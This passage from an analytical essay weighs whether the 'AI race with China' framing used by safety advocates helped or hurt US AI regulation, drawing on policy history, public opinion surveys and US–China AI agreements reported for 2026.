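Critics start with the Biden administration. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that they had designed every move to keep China from winning at AI. Transformer thinks a cluster of donors and institutions shaped this outlook, including Schmidt's think tank, CSET and RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND. It also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder too, so the magazine had no obvious reason to exaggerate its donor's part in this.)

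These officials' belief that AGI might arrive soon justified both controls on China and caution at home. The Trump administration kept the idea that America must win but dropped much of the rest. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". On this account, advocates persuaded Washington to care about the race, but their opponents then defined winning as selling American technology everywhere, which made safety rules look like a burden with no matching benefit.

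The framing also made it harder to argue for cooperation. The Chinese participant at the 2025 Shanghai meeting said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan had weakened those in China who argued for safeguards. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

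These incidents show that talk of a race with China can do harm, but safety advocates weren't behind it in these cases. Trump's staff wrote the Action Plan, and one of Sanders's loudest critics was Doug Kelly, the head of the Facebook-funded American Edge Project. The advocates are to blame only if these people would have said something else without the advocates' example.

In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argued that people who warned of imminent catastrophe had given AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to Marcus, Amodei wouldn't let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without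 human supervision, so Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a weaker contract. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the doomers' claims.

Marcus's charge is against the message that AI will soon be very powerful, rather than the race framing. He mentions the race with China only once, to say that people have overplayed it because both countries will have their own language models whatever happens. His first draft was prompted by a tweet from Tegmark, who had opposed racing all along. If Marcus is right, anyone who tells a government that AI will soon be very powerful helps to start a scramble for it, including people who want a treaty. It is hard to see how anyone could argue for strict safety rules without making that claim.

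His evidence is also thin. Marcus offers no account from inside the Pentagon of what Hegseth had read or heard, and ChatGPT had already made language models famous while the companies promoted them constantly. He also believes the warnings were hype because language models are too unreliable to be close to AGI. Models such as Mythos have made that view much harder to defend, but his causal claim doesn't depend on it, because warnings can start a scramble just as easily when they are true.

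### The case that it didn't

The technology industry was citing competition with China to resist regulation by 2018, and the AI Now Institute's 2019 report described the "AI arms race" as a theme gaining ground. The companies had money, lobbyists and an obvious interest in the argument, so they didn't need to get it from people who worried that AI could cause human extinction.

One of the earliest uses of the AGI version of the argument came from an organisation that safety donors supported. When Altman warned intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with a safety mission, and Open Philanthropy was giving it $30 million. But the warning didn't get OpenAI the government money Altman wanted.

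We also can't infer much about what researchers said from their safety-foundation funding. Helen Toner, who wrote the 2018 warning about exaggeration, was by 2023 a senior figure at CSET, a safety-funded institution. In June of that year, the month Andreessen published his essay, she, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington shouldn't use China as an excuse to avoid regulation, because China's AI was weaker than Americans supposed and regulation wouldn't set the United States back.

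The sequence of events in Washington also counts against the claim that the framing backfired. The administration that imposed the chip controls in 2022 also issued an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The two policies coexisted for more than a year. If fear of China makes domestic rules impossible, an administration privately preoccupied with China should have been the least likely to adopt them.

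Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, so it can't have been the reason, though David Sacks later said it proved Trump right. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal the order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". That passage didn't mention China. Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order even if no safety advocate had talked about a race.

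Trump's advisers had other sources for their views. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI, as Transformer notes. Both firms had promoted the race with China for their own purposes. Biden's officials may have made the idea more respectable among Democrats, but Republicans removed the federal rules.

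Advocates can also point to policies that the race argument helped them win. The largest example is the chip controls. Congress and the White House probably would not have restricted a major American export because of AI risk alone. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites a *Washington Examiner* article that credited effective altruists in Washington with some of the strongest bills for preserving America's lead. He presents their motives as sincere, writing that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China" because they don't want dictators to have superintelligence. Concern about the race also brought attention to the theft of model weights, which the AI Action Plan addressed and advocates also wanted to prevent for safety reasons.

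California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, days after Trump issued an executive order threatening states that regulated AI. The Senate had already voted down a moratorium that would have blocked both laws. Their passage shows that the race framing didn't make safety laws impossible. But state politicians had less reason than those in Washington to care about China, so the state laws are poor evidence about the framing's effect on Congress. The framing could also have weakened the laws that did pass. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, though there is no sign that China was the reason.

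### Controls abroad, rules at home

A third view, that the framing worked for controls on China and failed for rules at home, fits the record better than either of these. An official who mainly wants America to stay ahead will find a policy that slows China attractive even when its safety benefits are uncertain, but will be inclined to oppose one that slows American companies, even by only a few days. Weight security falls in between because it slows American companies but also helps keep their model weights from China.

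An advocate who wins support for chip controls by arguing that America must stay ahead of China may not be able to transfer that support to a testing law. A senator persuaded by that argument will want to know how the law affects America's lead. The advocate could say, for example, that chip controls keep China six months further back, but would have to admit that a testing law does very little for the lead. The advocate then has to ask the senator to care about something else, after years of arguing that the race is what matters.

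The first problem with this view is that the controls weren't secure either, because Nvidia and the Trump administration could use the same consensus on staying ahead to justify selling chips. An argument based on the danger of advanced AI would have been harder for a chip seller to adopt, but it might never have won the controls.

The second is that domestic rules have lately gained more support in Washington than the view predicts. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, and OpenAI argued for binding federal duties without mentioning China. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos seems to have contributed more to this than any argument about a race. That suggests advocates can make a case for domestic rules without the race framing when people can see a danger for themselves, though it doesn't show they could have done so in 2022, when they had no ChatGPT to point to.

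It is very hard to establish how much of this the advocates caused, because the best evidence would be a record of what persuaded officials, and little of that exists. American lobbying disclosures list spending and the bills a lobbyist worked on, but not the arguments used. Insiders' accounts are few and often self-interested. The best known is Andreessen's description of his own conversations. In the Senate testimony that Leach analysed, the parts that touched on America's place in the world came mostly from company executives, which again suggests that the industry brought the argument into Congress.

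The case that the race framing backfired on domestic rules is therefore weak, since the federal rules fell for reasons that had little to do with safety advocates. The other half of the definition, that advocates made racing more likely, is more plausible. Nvidia and Facebook had talked about market share and regulation. The warning to officials that one country might soon gain a decisive and permanent advantage came mainly from Aschenbrenner, Amodei and people close to the Biden White House. An official who believes that warning has a much stronger reason to race than one who fears that American companies will lose customers. But the Trump White House mostly didn't accept the idea, and American companies were already racing each other and would have spent heavily on AI even if nobody in Washington had read *Situational Awareness*.

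### What the public thinks

Experiments that test the race framing directly seem to be rare. The most relevant dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that they randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone was then asked whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

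The nationalist article did little to change people's answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, while Hawking's had no clear effect. People generally agreed weakly with both investment and cooperation, and the correlation between their two answers was only −0.05, so most didn't see the policies as alternatives.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the race framing works, although the result looks encouraging for Tegmark's approach. All participants, including those given no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little effect because people had already absorbed that message. Also, the questions were about military spending and diplomacy, not safety rules for companies.

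Another result from the survey is evidence against blaming safety groups for the public's view of China. Before CSET existed, Zhang and Dafoe asked about each country separately, and 52 per cent of respondents rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent for America's.

More recent polls show that Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want rules for the technology. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 people surveyed in the spring of 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. The same share rated their concern about China leading at least 6 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so RAND concluded that the worry came from attitudes to China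 in general. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said it was not too important, or not at all important, for America to lead the world in developing AI.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a similar poll by the firm a year earlier, majorities also wanted to slow China's AI development. An earlier poll reported by TIME found a large majority sceptical of racing China without regulation at home.

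Poll answers like these depend heavily on the wording, because respondents give up nothing by choosing safety. Some sponsors also wanted a particular result. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers worried about AI, paid for the poll that Jones (2026) describes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

A conjoint experiment avoids part of the problem because people choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random, and researchers then estimate how much each feature affected their choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, including the United States and China. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and international rules over national ones. The preference for safety was clear everywhere except China, where it pointed the same way but could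 have been due to chance (p = 0.072). The experiment didn't mention an AI race, so it can't show whether framing AI as a race would have changed these preferences.

These surveys suggest that the race framing probably didn't turn voters against safety rules. If it did any damage, it was among officials, who hear from lobbyists far more often than the public does. No published experiment seems to have tested the framing on officials.

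### Trump, Xi and the talks of late 2026

Biden's officials privately focused on beating China, but they held talks with Beijing about AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump then went further in some respects while talking about the race even more. Opponents of the race framing had expected it to prevent such cooperation.

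On 14 September 2026, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later, he and Xi ended a three-day summit in Washington by agreeing to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to begin a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

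In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Bessent had warned in the spring against letting any other country set the standard. On 10 November he said the two governments would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend, and safety advocates have wanted it for years.

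Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This agreement covers much more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, though neither side has described how it would check the other's compliance.

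The agreement didn't depend on easing the chip controls. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Triolo and others argue that the controls make cooperation on safety impossible, and the agreement is fairly strong evidence against that claim. Less tense relations might have produced more, though. So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military AI decisions.

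Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. In the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump similarly accepts guardrails only as long as they don't reduce America's lead by much. So the race framing hasn't stopped the two governments from talking, but it still limits what Trump will offer. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
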